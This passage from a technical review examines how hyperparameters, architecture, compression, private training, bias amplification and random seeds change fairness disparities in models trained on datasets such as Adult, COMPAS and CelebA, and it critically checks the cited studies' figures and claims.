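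On the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute, tuning the logistic regression cut the EOD from 0.49 to 0.05. But the overall true positive rate, the share of high earners the model recognised, fell from 0.42 to 0.04. As in the earlier COMPAS example, the gap is small largely because almost nobody gets the favourable decision. Chakraborty and colleagues call this "minor damage", although the true positive rate was just as low when they set FLASH to optimise fairness alone.

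Their best result is on COMPAS by race, where tuning the logistic regression lowered the EOD from 0.34 to 0.23 while the true positive rate stayed at 0.52 and the false positive rate rose from 0.28 to 0.31. (They write that COMPAS showed no improvement, which contradicts their table.) On Adult by race, the EOD fell from 0.21 to 0.03, but the true positive rate dropped from 0.42 to 0.12. In the remaining three comparisons, tuning the logistic regression did not change the EOD. Tuning the decision trees changed the EOD by at most 0.03.

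### Searching for the fairest and least fair settings

Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues looked for the whole range of disparities that a dataset and an algorithm allow, including the worst. Their tool, Parfait-ML, works as follows:

1. It trains a model with the library's default settings and measures accuracy, EOD and AOD on the validation set.
2. It picks a configuration from those it has kept so far, with a preference for recent ones, and changes one hyperparameter at random, for instance by raising a number by one unit.
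3. It trains a new model with the changed configuration on the same training records and measures it on the same validation set.
4. It keeps the new configuration if it extends the known range of bias at a given accuracy, in either the fair or the unfair direction. A result counts as valid only if its accuracy is at most one percentage point below the default's.
5. When time runs out, it sorts the configurations into two or three clusters with similar accuracy and bias.
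6. It trains a small decision tree, at most three questions deep, to predict from the hyperparameters which cluster a configuration belongs to. The questions in that tree are the explanation: they pick out the settings that separate biased models from less biased ones.

The researchers compared this search with two others. One drew configurations at random, and the other also kept configurations that made the library execute new lines of code, a common way to find bugs. Mutation found wider ranges than random drawing mainly for decision trees, where the gap between the lowest and highest EOD by sex on the Adult dataset was 0.53 with mutation and 0.41 with random drawing. Tracking which lines ran made no significant difference. The researchers conjecture that this is because the disparities come from poor choices of settings, not mistakes in the code.

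The experiment covered logistic regression, random forests, support vector machines, decision trees and discriminant analysis, which fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class and assigns a person to the likelier one. There were six tasks: income in Adult by sex and by race, German Credit by sex, COMPAS by sex and by race, and Bank Marketing by age. Bank Marketing uses records from a bank's sales campaign to predict who will subscribe to a product. The researchers repeated each four-hour search ten times, with 75% of the records for training and 25% for validation.

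For random forests on the Adult dataset, the EOD by sex ranged from 0.05 to 0.32, while accuracy stayed between 83.0% and 85.7%. For a single decision tree, the EOD ranged from almost zero to 0.50, with accuracy between 79.2% and 84.9%. Some of that spread comes from less accurate models, so the table includes only models within one percentage point of the best accuracy found for each task.

| Algorithm | Adult, sex | Adult, race | German Credit, sex | Bank, age | COMPAS, sex |
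|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.001–0.230 | 0.015–0.157 | 0.015–0.145 | 0.000–0.123 | 0.000–0.059 |
| Random forest | 0.075–0.230 | 0.048–0.155 | 0.019–0.098 | 0.000–0.053 | 0.000–0.058 |
| Support vector machine | 0.000–0.177 | 0.001–0.171 | 0.015–0.163 | 0.000–0.092 | 0.000–0.039 |
| Decision tree | 0.055–0.181 | 0.045–0.168 | 0.108–0.121 | 0.002–0.073 | 0.000–0.049 |
| Discriminant analysis | 0.000–0.137 | 0.064–0.209 | 0.033–0.200 | 0.004–0.105 | 0.000–0.008 |

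The restriction narrows the single tree's EOD range on Adult by sex to between 0.055 and 0.181, but it barely changes the range for logistic regression. Two developers could train logistic regression on the same census records and reach almost the same accuracy, but one model could have an EOD of 0.001 and the other 0.230.

The paper's printed formula for the true positive rate divides by the whole group instead of its qualified members, but the software must have used the standard definition. In Adult, about 30% of men and 11% of women earn more than $50,000, so the printed formula could never give a gap above roughly 0.30, yet the decision trees reached a gap of 0.50.

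The random forest has a wider range on Adult than logistic regression has on COMPAS, where values run only from 0 to 0.06 even among all valid models. This difference is mostly due to the datasets, since logistic regression also reaches 0.230 on Adult and every algorithm has a narrow range on COMPAS. The table therefore does not show that random forests are more sensitive to their settings.

The range of disparities on COMPAS may also be narrow because the models in this experiment made so few errors that no setting could distribute them very unequally. The models predicted reoffending with up to 97% accuracy, far better than others achieve on these data. The true and false positive rates that Chakraborty and colleagues report for their untuned logistic regression, 0.52 and 0.28, imply an accuracy between 52% and 72%. One of the 28 columns that Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues used probably comes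 close to revealing whether a person reoffended, which would explain the high accuracy.

The two teams also disagree about the EOD of logistic regression with default settings on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute. Chakraborty and colleagues found 0.49, while Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues found 0.097. That difference is larger than the whole range Parfait-ML could produce by changing the algorithm's settings. Neither paper explains it, but a likely cause is that the teams prepared the census columns differently.

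### How much of the range is real

Parfait-ML searches for extremes, so its ranges show how large or small disparities can be, not how large they usually are. The default random forest on Adult by sex had an EOD of 0.054, close to the lowest value the search found, so a developer who kept the defaults would have avoided nearly all of the disparity that bad settings could add. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues do not estimate how often developers choose configurations near the top of the range. The configurations that the search kept can't provide that estimate, because it kept them for being extreme.

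Some of the low values also appear to come from models that approve nearly everyone. In shorter runs on German Credit, the support vector machine and the decision tree both reached an EOD of zero at an accuracy of 70.4%. A model that approved every borrower would score about the same, because about 70% of the borrowers in that dataset count as good risks. The accuracy requirement did not exclude such models, because the defaults were less accurate, at 62.8% and 66.0%. The paper reports accuracy, EOD and AOD but not true positive rates, so it is hard to tell how many other low values come from models that approve nearly everyone or, as in the 2019 experiment, nearly no one.

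Chance also widens the range of disparities. The search selected the extreme models by their disparity on the validation set, and the paper reports their disparity on that same set. The search is more likely to select a model that looks unusually unfair partly because of who happened to be in the validation set, and the paper does not measure the model's disparity again on different people.

The size of this problem depends on the dataset. If two groups have the same true positive rate p, the gap between their measured rates has a standard error of

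√( p(1 − p) × (1/n<sub>A</sub> + 1/n<sub>B</sub>) )

where n<sub>A</sub> and n<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of qualified people in the validation set. German Credit has 1,000 records, so its validation set has 250, including roughly 125 creditworthy men and 50 creditworthy women. With p at 0.85, the standard error is about 0.06. A model with no real gap would then show one above 0.12 about one time in twenty. The entire range in the table for random forests on German Credit, from 0.019 to 0.098, lies below that value. The higher values for other algorithms are harder to dismiss, but each is the most extreme of thousands of models.

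Chance cannot explain the results on Adult. The validation set has about 12,200 records, including roughly 2,480 men and 440 women with high incomes. Even if the true positive rate were 0.5 for both groups, where the error is largest, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 0.026. The range for random forests is about six times as wide.

Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times to allow for randomness in the search, and their confidence intervals describe how much the searches differed. For logistic regression on Adult by sex, the highest EOD was 23.0% with an interval of plus or minus 0.0, which means the searches kept finding the same extreme. The intervals do not measure uncertainty about how the model would treat a different sample of people.

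Better methods have appeared since. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) replaces fixed thresholds with two tests of whether groups receive favourable decisions at different rates, one for large groups and a Bayesian one for small groups. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, uses this work to argue that common measures often flag noise in small groups while missing real disparities in larger ones. He proposes calculating the smallest disparity that a test can detect in a group of a given size. A developer running a search like Parfait-ML's would also need a third set of records, left unused until the search is over.

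Studies with other designs suggest that settings matter even without such a determined search. *Fair Bayesian Optimization* (2020) drew configurations at random and plotted the accuracy and unfairness of each model. At a given accuracy, unfairness varied widely. Between two of the random forests, unfairness fell from 0.13 to 0.04 while accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.67. The paper chose that pair to illustrate its point, so it too is a favourable case, but finding it did not require a search for the worst settings.

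Developers normally tune hyperparameters for predictive performance alone. In *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021) added fairness as a goal to three common tuning methods and tested them on a real case of fraud in bank account applications and on three research datasets. The resulting models were on average 111% fairer and 6% worse at prediction than those from ordinary tuning, with the same amount of training. The fairness gain is relative, so it can't be compared directly with the EOD ranges in the table, but it suggests that ordinary tuning often selects a model with more disparity than the data require.

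A recent benchmark, *Where to Intervene?* (2026), found a much smaller effect. It tested 25 combinations of hyperparameters for each of several learning methods, and the trade-off between accuracy and fairness changed only slightly. Those methods limit disparity during training, and the benchmark held that limit fixed. It also used synthetic data made to protect privacy. The result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary algorithms, but it is reasonable to expect hyperparameters to matter less when the training objective itself restricts disparity.

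Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues say their result shows that hyperparameters can amplify or suppress the biases in the input data. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because it compares models only with one another. It doesn't measure the disparity in the training labels, so it can't show whether the link between group and outcome is stronger in any model than in its data.

### Which settings matter, and in which direction

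The 2022 study comes closest to a general rule in its clusters and their explanations. On Adult by sex, Parfait-ML sorted the random forests into three clusters, two of which had similar accuracy but very different AOD. A limit on the features tried at each split and a minimum leaf size separated the biased forests from the others. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues explain the role of leaf size as in the bank example above, where disadvantaged groups tend to have fewer records and predictions from large leaves reflect the majority.

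They then looked for settings that kept appearing. Six tasks, three search methods and ten runs gave 180 explanatory trees for each algorithm.

| Algorithm | Settings that appeared most often | Trees out of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Features tried at each split | 170 |
| | Minimum leaf size | 160 |
| Decision tree | Features tried at each split | 114 |
| | Minimum leaf size | 114 |
| Logistic regression | Solver | 175 |
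| | Tolerance | 53 |
| | Whether to fit an intercept | 50 |
| Discriminant analysis | Tolerance | 141 |
| Support vector machine | Degree | 53 |

For random forests and decision trees, the same two settings appeared on all four datasets, and the researchers conclude that these settings influence fairness systematically. They do not claim this for support vector machines, where no setting appeared often, or for discriminant analysis, where the harmful tolerance values changed from task to task.

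In logistic regression, the solver is the numerical routine that finds the best weights, and the tolerance determines when it stops. For a given objective, there is normally one best solution, which every solver should reach if it runs for long enough. When a change of solver changes the disparity, probably either one routine stopped early or the two were in effect solving slightly different problems. The intercept is a constant added to every applicant's score, so removing it can shift many people across the cut-off at once.

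The direction of these effects also varies within the study. For the Adult dataset with sex as the protected attribute, the explanatory tree links the newton-cg solver with an intercept to the more biased cluster. In the summary across all tasks, the same combination often gives low bias.

*Fair Bayesian Optimization* offers an independent check, since a different team measured which settings most influenced unfairness. The team defined unfairness as the difference between the groups' rates of favourable decisions, according to the paper's conference poster. The most influential settings controlled regularisation, which keeps a model simple so that it does not fit the quirks of its training data. These settings were the maximum depth of the trees in random forests and the penalty on large weights in a linear model. The researchers conjecture that simpler models are less able to distinguish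 between the groups.

That seems to conflict with Parfait-ML's finding, because Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues associate a minimum leaf size with more bias, even though it also keeps a tree simple. The different measures of bias may explain part of the conflict. If a simple model can't distinguish the groups, it tends to approve them at similar rates, which lowers the measure in *Fair Bayesian Optimization*. It can still refuse the qualified members of a small group because it hasn't learned how they differ from everyone else, which raises the EOD. Another possible reason, suggested by the bank example, is that the effect of simplicity depends on whether the difference between the groups in the records is real or a labelling error.

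Neither team ran the most direct test, changing one setting at a time while holding the others fixed and repeating this on many splits of the data. The explanatory trees show which settings tend to occur with biased models among the configurations the search kept. A setting can appear in a tree because it affects the disparity or because the search happened to change it together with another setting that does.

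### Predicting a disparity from the settings

If settings have a regular effect on disparity, a model's disparity should be predictable from its settings without training the model. Robles Herrera and colleagues tested this in 2024. They ran Parfait-ML for four hours on each of 30 combinations of algorithm and task and recorded the settings and AOD of every model. They then trained four kinds of prediction method on 80% of these records and tested them on the other 20%.

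They scored the predictions by R², which compares the squared errors with those of someone who always guesses the average AOD:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

A perfect prediction scores 1 and the constant guess scores 0. A negative value means that the predictions are worse than the constant guess.

The best method for predicting disparity, an average of many regression trees, reached an R² of at least 0.95 in 12 of the 30 cases and at least 0.80 in 22. Disparity was almost perfectly predictable for discriminant analysis on every task. It was harder to predict for random forests, with an R² of 0.57 for COMPAS by sex and 0.66 for Adult by race. Much of the variation in disparity between configurations on a fixed dataset is therefore predictable from the hyperparameters.

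The scores probably overstate the method's performance somewhat. Parfait-ML creates most configurations by changing a single setting of an earlier one, so a random split into training and test records will often put nearly identical configurations on both sides. This makes the test easier than predicting the disparity of an unfamiliar configuration. All the models for a task also shared the same validation set, so the predictor could learn patterns specific to that sample as well as more general ones.

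The researchers tested the predictor on American census data from 2014, 2015 and 2018, with sex and race as protected attributes. Within a single year, it worked well, with an R² of at least 0.80 in 28 of 30 cases. For a harder test, they trained it on one year's models and tested it on another's.

| Test | Cases | R² above 0.95 | No positive R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 2014 and 2015, in either direction | 20 | 4 | 8 |
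| From 2014 or 2015 to 2018 | 20 | 4 | 12 |

A one-year shift made prediction useless for decision trees in all four cases and for random forests in three of four. The four successes in each row were logistic regression and discriminant analysis with sex as the protected attribute. For logistic regression, a predictor trained on 2014 data still had an R² of 0.96 on 2018 data. With race as the attribute, R² for the same algorithm was 0.62 after one year and no longer positive after four.

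These failures show that the disparity a configuration produces depends on the data, even when the task and the columns stay the same. They do not show that good settings become bad ones, because R² can be negative even when the predicted order is right. Suppose the predicted AODs of three configurations are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, and a year later the true values are 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25. R² is −5 because every true value is 0.10 higher than predicted, but the order is the same and the first configuration is still the best choice.

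Something like this may have happened with decision trees. With sex as the attribute, the error of the constant guess was roughly twice as large in the test from 2014 to 2015 as in the test within 2015, which suggests that the overall level of disparity changed. Robles Herrera and colleagues do not report whether the configurations kept the same ranking, which a developer choosing between settings would most need to know.

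### Testing the rules on neighbouring datasets

In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers later examined whether advice about settings holds up when a dataset changes slightly. They used causal graphs, which are diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effect. An algorithm can estimate such a graph from data, but it often can't determine which way an arrow points. In Adult, for instance, sex and occupation are related, but the algorithm they used could not determine whether the arrow should run from sex to occupation or the reverse, and both versions are compatible with the data.

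The researchers took six datasets, estimated a graph for each and listed the versions of it that the data allowed. For every version, they estimated the strength of each arrow and used these estimates to generate artificial records, discarding any that lay too far from the real ones. Two datasets generated in this way are neighbours because they are based on slightly different explanations of how the same kind of population came about, so a sound rule about hyperparameter settings should hold for both.

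To test hyperparameters, they ran Parfait-ML's search on logistic regression for four hours, selected 500 configurations and calculated which settings most influenced the EOD. They repeated the experiment 30 times. For each of the six datasets, they report the four most influential settings in two neighbouring versions.

The two lists share no settings for Adult or the heart disease data, and only one for each of the other four datasets. On Adult, the solver ranked among the top four in one version but not the other, although the two graphs differ by only one arrow. Whether to fit an intercept ranked among the top four in exactly one version of every dataset. Monjezi and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence for universally "fair" or "unfair" hyperparameters.

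The paired lists overlap less than they would by chance. The lists contain nine different settings in total. Two lists of four drawn at random from those nine would share 1.8 settings on average, while these pairs share 0.7. This is probably because the method searches for pairs of graphs that contradict each other. The results show that a small change in causal structure can overturn a ranking of settings, but not how often a typical change would do so.

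The lists also omit effect sizes. If no setting changes the EOD by much, the order of influence will be close to random, and a complete reshuffle would matter little. If the effects are large, a developer who relied on last year's advice could choose a setting that now harms the group it was supposed to protect.

The paper's introduction states that the hyperparameters of logistic regression "remain robust" for group fairness when the causal graph changes slightly, but its results section reports that even the setting that most often ranked highly was not robust, and that no setting influenced fairness systematically. These statements could both be true if the settings had small effects everywhere, or if "robust" referred to the EOD of particular configurations rather than the ranking of settings. The paper gives no figures for either reading, and the only detailed results it prints support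 the statement in the results section.

The census comparison by Robles Herrera and colleagues fits the introduction better, at least for sex, because the link between logistic regression's settings and its AOD barely changed in four years. That comparison followed real changes in one population, while Monjezi and colleagues searched for the worst case in artificial records from simple linear models. The link may be stable in some populations but not in others that look much the same.

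Monjezi and colleagues did not repeat the hyperparameter test with random forests or decision trees, so the test did not cover the minimum leaf size or the limit on features at each split, which are the strongest candidates for a general rule.

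## How architecture, training method and chance change disparities

Developers make more choices with neural networks than with decision trees or logistic regression. They choose how to arrange the layers, which routine adjusts the weights and when to stop training. Some then shrink the network or add privacy protection for the people in the training data. Chance also affects the trained network, because the random seed sets the starting weights and the order of the training records. Researchers have varied each of these while keeping the training data the same.

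### Architecture

Face identification software compares a photograph of an unknown person with a gallery of known people. A neural network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and the software finds the gallery photograph whose numbers are closest. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) examined whether the network's architecture affects how well this works for women and for men.

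In one study, researchers trained 29 published architectures on gender-balanced subsets of two collections of face photographs, CelebA and VGGFace2, in 355 training runs. They also varied the optimiser (the routine that adjusts the weights), the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and the head (the last layer and its training objective). They kept all other hyperparameters fixed.

Error here is the share of test photographs whose closest match shows a different person. A photograph's rank is the number of photographs of other people that are closer to it than the one of the same person, so a correct match has rank 0. Rank disparity is the difference between the average ranks of men and women. Among models with an error below 30%, error and rank disparity were only weakly correlated, at 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2. A developer who picks the most accurate architecture therefore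 can't assume that its disparity will be small.

Dooley and colleagues then searched for better designs. They started from an accurate architecture, the Dual Path Network (DPN), and allowed nine options for each of three operations in its repeating block, which gives 729 architectures. They also searched over the head, optimiser and learning rate, aiming for both low error and low disparity. They compared the results with three standard ways of reducing bias in face recognition: flipping some training labels of the group with better accuracy, giving the groups different margins in the training objective, and removing information about the protected attribute from the network's output (SensitiveNets). The table shows error and rank disparity on VGGFace2.

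| Mitigation | Found by the search | DPN | ReXNet | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.66%; 0.23 | 3.56%; 0.27 | 4.09%; 0.27 | 5.47%; 0.38 |
| Flipped labels | 4.95%; 0.18 | 5.87%; 0.32 | 5.73%; 0.45 | 5.75%; 0.44 |
| Different margins | 4.14%; 0.25 | 6.06%; 0.36 | 5.47%; 0.26 | 5.23%; 0.25 |
| SensitiveNets | 6.20%; 0.41 | 4.76%; 0.34 | 4.75%; 0.25 | 5.03%; 0.30 |

The searched architecture had a smaller disparity than any of the published ones, with or without mitigation. But its disparity was only a little smaller than the ordinary DPN's, and the DPN made slightly fewer errors. This does not fit the paper's claim that its models beat all other high-performing architectures on both disparity and errors, often by large margins.

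The reported margin is much larger on CelebA, where the best model found by the search had an error of 3.22% and a disparity of 1.96, compared with 11.30% and 4.6 for the comparison model, ArcFace. But elsewhere the paper reports an error of 4.35% for ArcFace on the same dataset, so the comparison may have used a poorly performing version of ArcFace.

The CelebA results also show how much the effect of changing the data can depend on the architecture. Flipping labels cut the disparity from 2.18 to 0.03 in one of the three searched architectures, but in the other two it more than doubled the disparity and pushed the error above 12%.

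Dooley and colleagues conclude that biases are "inherent to neural network architectures themselves". They cite earlier work in which face recognition networks with random, untrained weights showed disparities much like those of trained ones. An untrained network has learned nothing from any dataset, so its disparity can only come from its design, its random weights and the test photographs. Training data may still contribute to the disparities in trained networks, because balancing the number of men and women does not make their photographs equally easy to tell apart. The experiment by Dooley and colleagues shows that architecture can change a disparity on fixed data, but not whether architecture matters more than data, because they did not vary the gender balance.

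### Optimisers, starting weights and objectives

A newer study, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026), tuned ordinary image classifiers on seven datasets and compared the effect of the architecture's size with that of other choices. The optimiser, its learning rate and the use of pretrained weights clearly influenced both accuracy and disparities. Depth, batch size (the number of records per adjustment) and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) had weaker or inconsistent effects. The best optimiser varied by dataset, with SGD doing better on CelebA and Adam on a set of skin photographs.

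This doesn't contradict the face identification study, which compared different designs and not just deeper and shallower versions of one. Pretrained weights are hard to classify as either data or configuration, because a developer who downloads them is choosing a setting but also bringing in the effects of someone else's training data.

Tan and colleagues found that most specialised mitigation methods did not reliably outperform a well-tuned ordinary model. However, they selected the candidate model closest to the best accuracy observed for each group, which requires knowing each person's group. A developer who tunes for overall accuracy alone may get a worse result.

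Changing the training objective could still have a large effect. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise wavy hair, a method that penalises gaps between men and women during training reduced the AOD from about 0.18 to 0.06. Accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.6%.

Tan and colleagues' strongest recommendation is RandAugment, which randomly rotates, shifts or otherwise alters the training pictures. On average, accuracy for the worse-off group rose on six of the seven datasets and stayed the same on the other, but the gap between the groups widened on five. These averages support the claim that RandAugment helps both groups, but not the paper's claim that it consistently improves parity.

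### Compression

Developers often compress a trained network so that it can run on a phone or cost less to use. Pruning sets many of its weights to zero, usually those already close to zero, and quantisation stores the weights with fewer digits. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) found that networks with radically different numbers of weights can have similar overall accuracy but behave very differently on a narrow subset of examples.

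The likely reason is again that rare cases add little to the total error. Thousands of records strengthen the weights that help with common cases, but few strengthen those that help only with unusual cases, so the latter are more likely to stay small and be removed. If 2% of photographs show a rare kind of face and pruning lowers accuracy on them from 80% to 60%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points.

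*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020) found that, in a network trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA, the photographs most affected by compression disproportionately showed people with attributes that were rare in the training set. The training photographs were the same before and after compression, so compression caused the change, but the rarity of those attributes helped determine which photographs it affected.

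A later study, *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), found that compressed and uncompressed networks were both prone to amplify bias, so a disparity in a pruned network may have existed before pruning. The study also included a manual check of the CelebA labels. People found attributes such as "pointy nose" hard to judge, neckties were often outside the cropped picture, and lipstick was hard to recognise without clues such as the person's gender. Some of the apparent damage from pruning may therefore involve pictures that nobody could label reliably. Pruning need not increase bias, and Dooley and colleagues mention a proposal to use it to reduce bias in face recognition.

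### Private training

Some developers train networks with differential privacy, which limits what anyone can learn from the finished model about one person in the training data. Formally, if two datasets x and y differ in one record, a training procedure M must satisfy the following for every set S of possible results:

P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · P(M(y) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small probability that the guarantee fails.

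The usual method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DPSGD), changes how the network learns from each record. In ordinary training, every record produces a gradient, the change in the weights that would most quickly reduce the error on that record. DPSGD shortens (clips) any gradient longer than a fixed limit and adds random noise to the total. Both steps can harm small groups more than large ones.

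Suppose a batch contains 90 records from group A with gradients of length 1, and 10 from group B with gradients of length 4 because the network still fits B badly. Suppose the gradients within each group all point the same way. In ordinary training, A's gradients add up to a length of 90 and B's to 40. Clipping each gradient to a maximum length of 1 leaves A's total at 90 but cuts B's to 10. Noise with a typical size of 5 in each direction is then small compared with A's total but half as large as B's.

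*Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence for this effect. Bagdasaryan and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2019 and identified group imbalance as a main cause. Later studies found it even when the groups were balanced. One found that an overrepresented group can be affected most if its records produce larger gradients, for example because its data are more complex. Another attributed the effect to a change in the direction of the combined gradient. In the example above, clipping turns that gradient away from B and towards A.

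In 2023, de Oliveira and colleagues suggested that the harm arises mainly when developers reuse settings that worked for a non-private model, and that tuning the private model separately can avoid it. Demelius and colleagues tested this on four tabular datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, and two image datasets. They tried up to 384 combinations of settings for the private models, held the privacy parameter ε at 5 in the main experiments, and used significance tests to decide whether a disparity had changed.

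Private training reduced overall performance, but its effect on disparities depended on the dataset and the metric. On Adult, it widened the gap between men and women in accuracy but not in AUC. Tuning the private models directly did not reliably remove the extra disparity, although it could balance performance and fairness better than reusing the settings from the non-private models. Tuning also leaks some information about the training data, which weakens the privacy protection.

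The image results are less informative about discrimination than the tabular ones because one image task compared people with and without glasses, and the other compared the handwritten digits 2 and 8 after the researchers had removed about 90% of the 8s.

Very strong privacy protection can even narrow a gap, because it adds enough noise to make the model's decisions close to random for everybody. The small disparity then does not benefit the disadvantaged group, as with the models that approved almost nobody.

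### Hooker's argument and a reply

Sara Hooker, who led the 2019 compression study, built a general argument on findings of this kind. In outline, Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, argues as follows:

1. Many researchers believe that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset. If they are right, the remedy is to repair the data.
2. Repairs such as resampling or reweighting are costly. They require developers to know in advance which features cause the harm, and to have complete labels for protected attributes and all their proxies.
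3. Developers seldom meet those conditions, because real data are messy and nobody can anticipate every harmful feature.
4. Design choices also affect accuracy for underrepresented groups. FinRegLab's summary of the essay gives the length of training and the use of differential privacy as examples.
5. Models are therefore not impartial. Some designs are better than others, and changing the design can be less burdensome than comprehensive data collection.

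The second and third steps are about the cost of repairing data. They could be true even if data caused every disparity, so they support Hooker's practical advice more than her claim about causes. *Bias in the Machine?*, which draws on her essay, adds that a system may act on proxies even when developers meet the conditions.

The claim about causes depends on the fourth step. An obvious reply is that pruning, clipping and noise don't use information about group membership. They harm one group more because its records are rarer, harder to fit or otherwise different. If the groups were alike in all these respects, no design choice would systematically favour one of them. This reply is compatible with Hooker's statement that a trained model can amplify "undesirable biases in the training data".

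Uneven data may be necessary for these effects, but that doesn't make data the main source, because the design choice is necessary too. When two networks learn from identical records and only the pruned one performs poorly for people with rare features, pruning caused the difference.

"Uneven" also covers many differences that aren't faults in the data. A minority has fewer records than the majority in any representative dataset, and a large group's records may be more varied. Developers can't remove these differences by correcting errors. Collecting extra records from the minority may help, and so may leaving the network unpruned.

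### When a model amplifies what the data contain

If the reply is right, a model trained on data with no association between group and outcome should have nothing to amplify. Testing this requires a measure that compares the model's decisions with its data. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, proposed one that later researchers adopted. For two groups and two outcomes, it is the average of four terms, one for each group a and outcome t:

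s<sub>at</sub> · [ P(model predicts t | a) − P(data record t | a) ]

The sign s<sub>at</sub> is +1 if the outcome is more common in that group than overall, and −1 otherwise. The model strengthens the association in the data if the average is positive, reproduces it if the average is zero, and weakens it if the average is negative.

In the earlier loan example, the recorded repayment rates are 60% for group A and 48% for group B, and a model with a proxy approves everyone in A and no one in B. The two terms are 0.40 each for A and 0.48 each for B, so the amplification is 0.44. The model's scores match the recorded rates exactly, so all of the amplification comes from the cut-off.

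*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) found a similar effect in outcomes, without comparing groups. When features separate two outcomes poorly, even the most accurate classifier possible may nearly always predict the one that is only slightly more common. Some amplification therefore results from aiming for accurate yes-or-no decisions, whatever the architecture.

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, measured how bias amplification varies. To control the link between group and outcome, they used pictures of clothing and everyday objects and inverted some of them, as in a photographic negative. The inverted pictures formed one group and the ordinary pictures the other. They randomly assigned each type of object to a positive or a negative class, then inverted pictures in the positive class at a rate of ½ − ε and pictures in the negative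 class at a rate of ½ + ε, where ε measures bias and is unrelated to the ε used for privacy. At ε = 0, the group carried no information about the class, and at ε = ½ it determined the class completely.

When ε was zero, the networks did not amplify bias, as predicted in the reply to Hooker. At intermediate values, they consistently amplified it, and the amplification generally increased with ε until ε was close to its maximum. The groups differed only in how the pictures looked, so the experiment can't rule out that design affects disparities between real groups whose data differ in other ways.

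Hall and colleagues then held the amount of bias fixed and changed one part of the configuration or the data at a time:

- **Model size.** They varied the depth from 8 to 110 layers and also varied the width and the weight decay. Amplification was lowest at an intermediate capacity and rose on both sides. They suggest that a small network relies on the easiest clue, which here is whether the picture is a negative, while a large one can use that clue as well as the object to become more confident.
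- **Training length.** Amplification was strongest early in training and then declined as the network learned to recognise the objects. It rose slightly each time the learning rate dropped.
- **Amount of data.** Networks amplified less when trained on very few or very many pictures. With very few, they probably failed to learn the association at all.
- **Ease of recognising the group.** The researchers blended two pictures, one that showed the group and one that showed the class. The networks weakened the bias when the group was hard to see and amplified it when the group was more visible than the class.

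The last result resembles Jones and colleagues' finding that false labels do more harm when a classifier can easily recognise the group. The first result may help explain why studies of tabular data disagree about simple models. Simplicity can stop a model from using group membership, but a very simple model may use little else if membership is the easiest thing to learn.

The best weight decay for accuracy, 0.00019, also differed from the best for limiting amplification, 0.00052. Hall and colleagues advise developers to tune for both but acknowledge that this requires group labels. This requirement weakens the practical advantage Hooker claims for design changes, although labelling a validation set is much less work than labelling all the training data.

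Tan and colleagues found that depth and weight decay had only weak effects on real groups, so the size of the effects in this artificial task may not carry over. Low amplification also doesn't make a model fair, because a model that exactly reproduces a discriminatory pattern in its data has an amplification score of zero.

*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) later derived mathematical predictions of amplification and reported that they held in experiments repeated with 25 random seeds.

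### Chance

Two developers can use the same data, architecture and hyperparameters and still get different disparities because their random seeds differ. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh, Chang and colleagues, 2023) separated the effect of the starting weights from the effect of the order of the records. The software reshuffles the records for each epoch, or pass through the training data.

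Their main task was to predict income from American census data, with gender as the protected attribute. They trained a small network 50 times with a fixed data order and different starting weights, then 50 times with fixed starting weights and different data orders. They used the same split between training and test records every time.

The AOD rose and fell almost identically in runs that used the same data order, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.04 for runs that shared only their starting weights. The pattern held on two other tasks and for other measures, batch sizes and learning rates. Data order therefore caused nearly all the variation in disparity, while overall performance varied far less.

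The records the network had been trained on most recently had the strongest influence. In a single run, the AOD could change considerably from one epoch to the next, even after accuracy had settled. Among women with high incomes, the rarest category, the share whose predicted outcome changed at least once during the later epochs was almost twice as high as in any other category, so here too a feature of the configuration had the most effect where data were scarce.

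Ganesh and colleagues then reordered the records for one final epoch, without adding or removing any, so that it ended with equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women. This reduced the disparity about as well as established mitigation methods did. An order that ended with three low-earning women for every high-earning one increased the disparity without much loss of overall performance. A developer could therefore make a model discriminate in a way that inspecting the dataset would not reveal.

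In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) compared the effects of chance and a deliberate design choice in speech recognition. They adapted the model Granite-Speech-2B using 460 hours of recorded English. They varied the random seed and how strongly the model compresses audio before transcribing it, from 168 units per ten seconds down to 63. Every run used the same data and starting weights.

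Their main measure was the difference between the highest and lowest word error rates across ethnic groups, divided by the overall word error rate. They trained nine models, one for each combination of three compression levels and three random seeds, and calculated how much of the variation in each gap was associated with compression level and how much with the seed.

| Gap between groups | Share due to seed | Share due to compression |
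|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 85.3% | 8.3% |
| Gender | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| Age | 4.9% | 90.8% |

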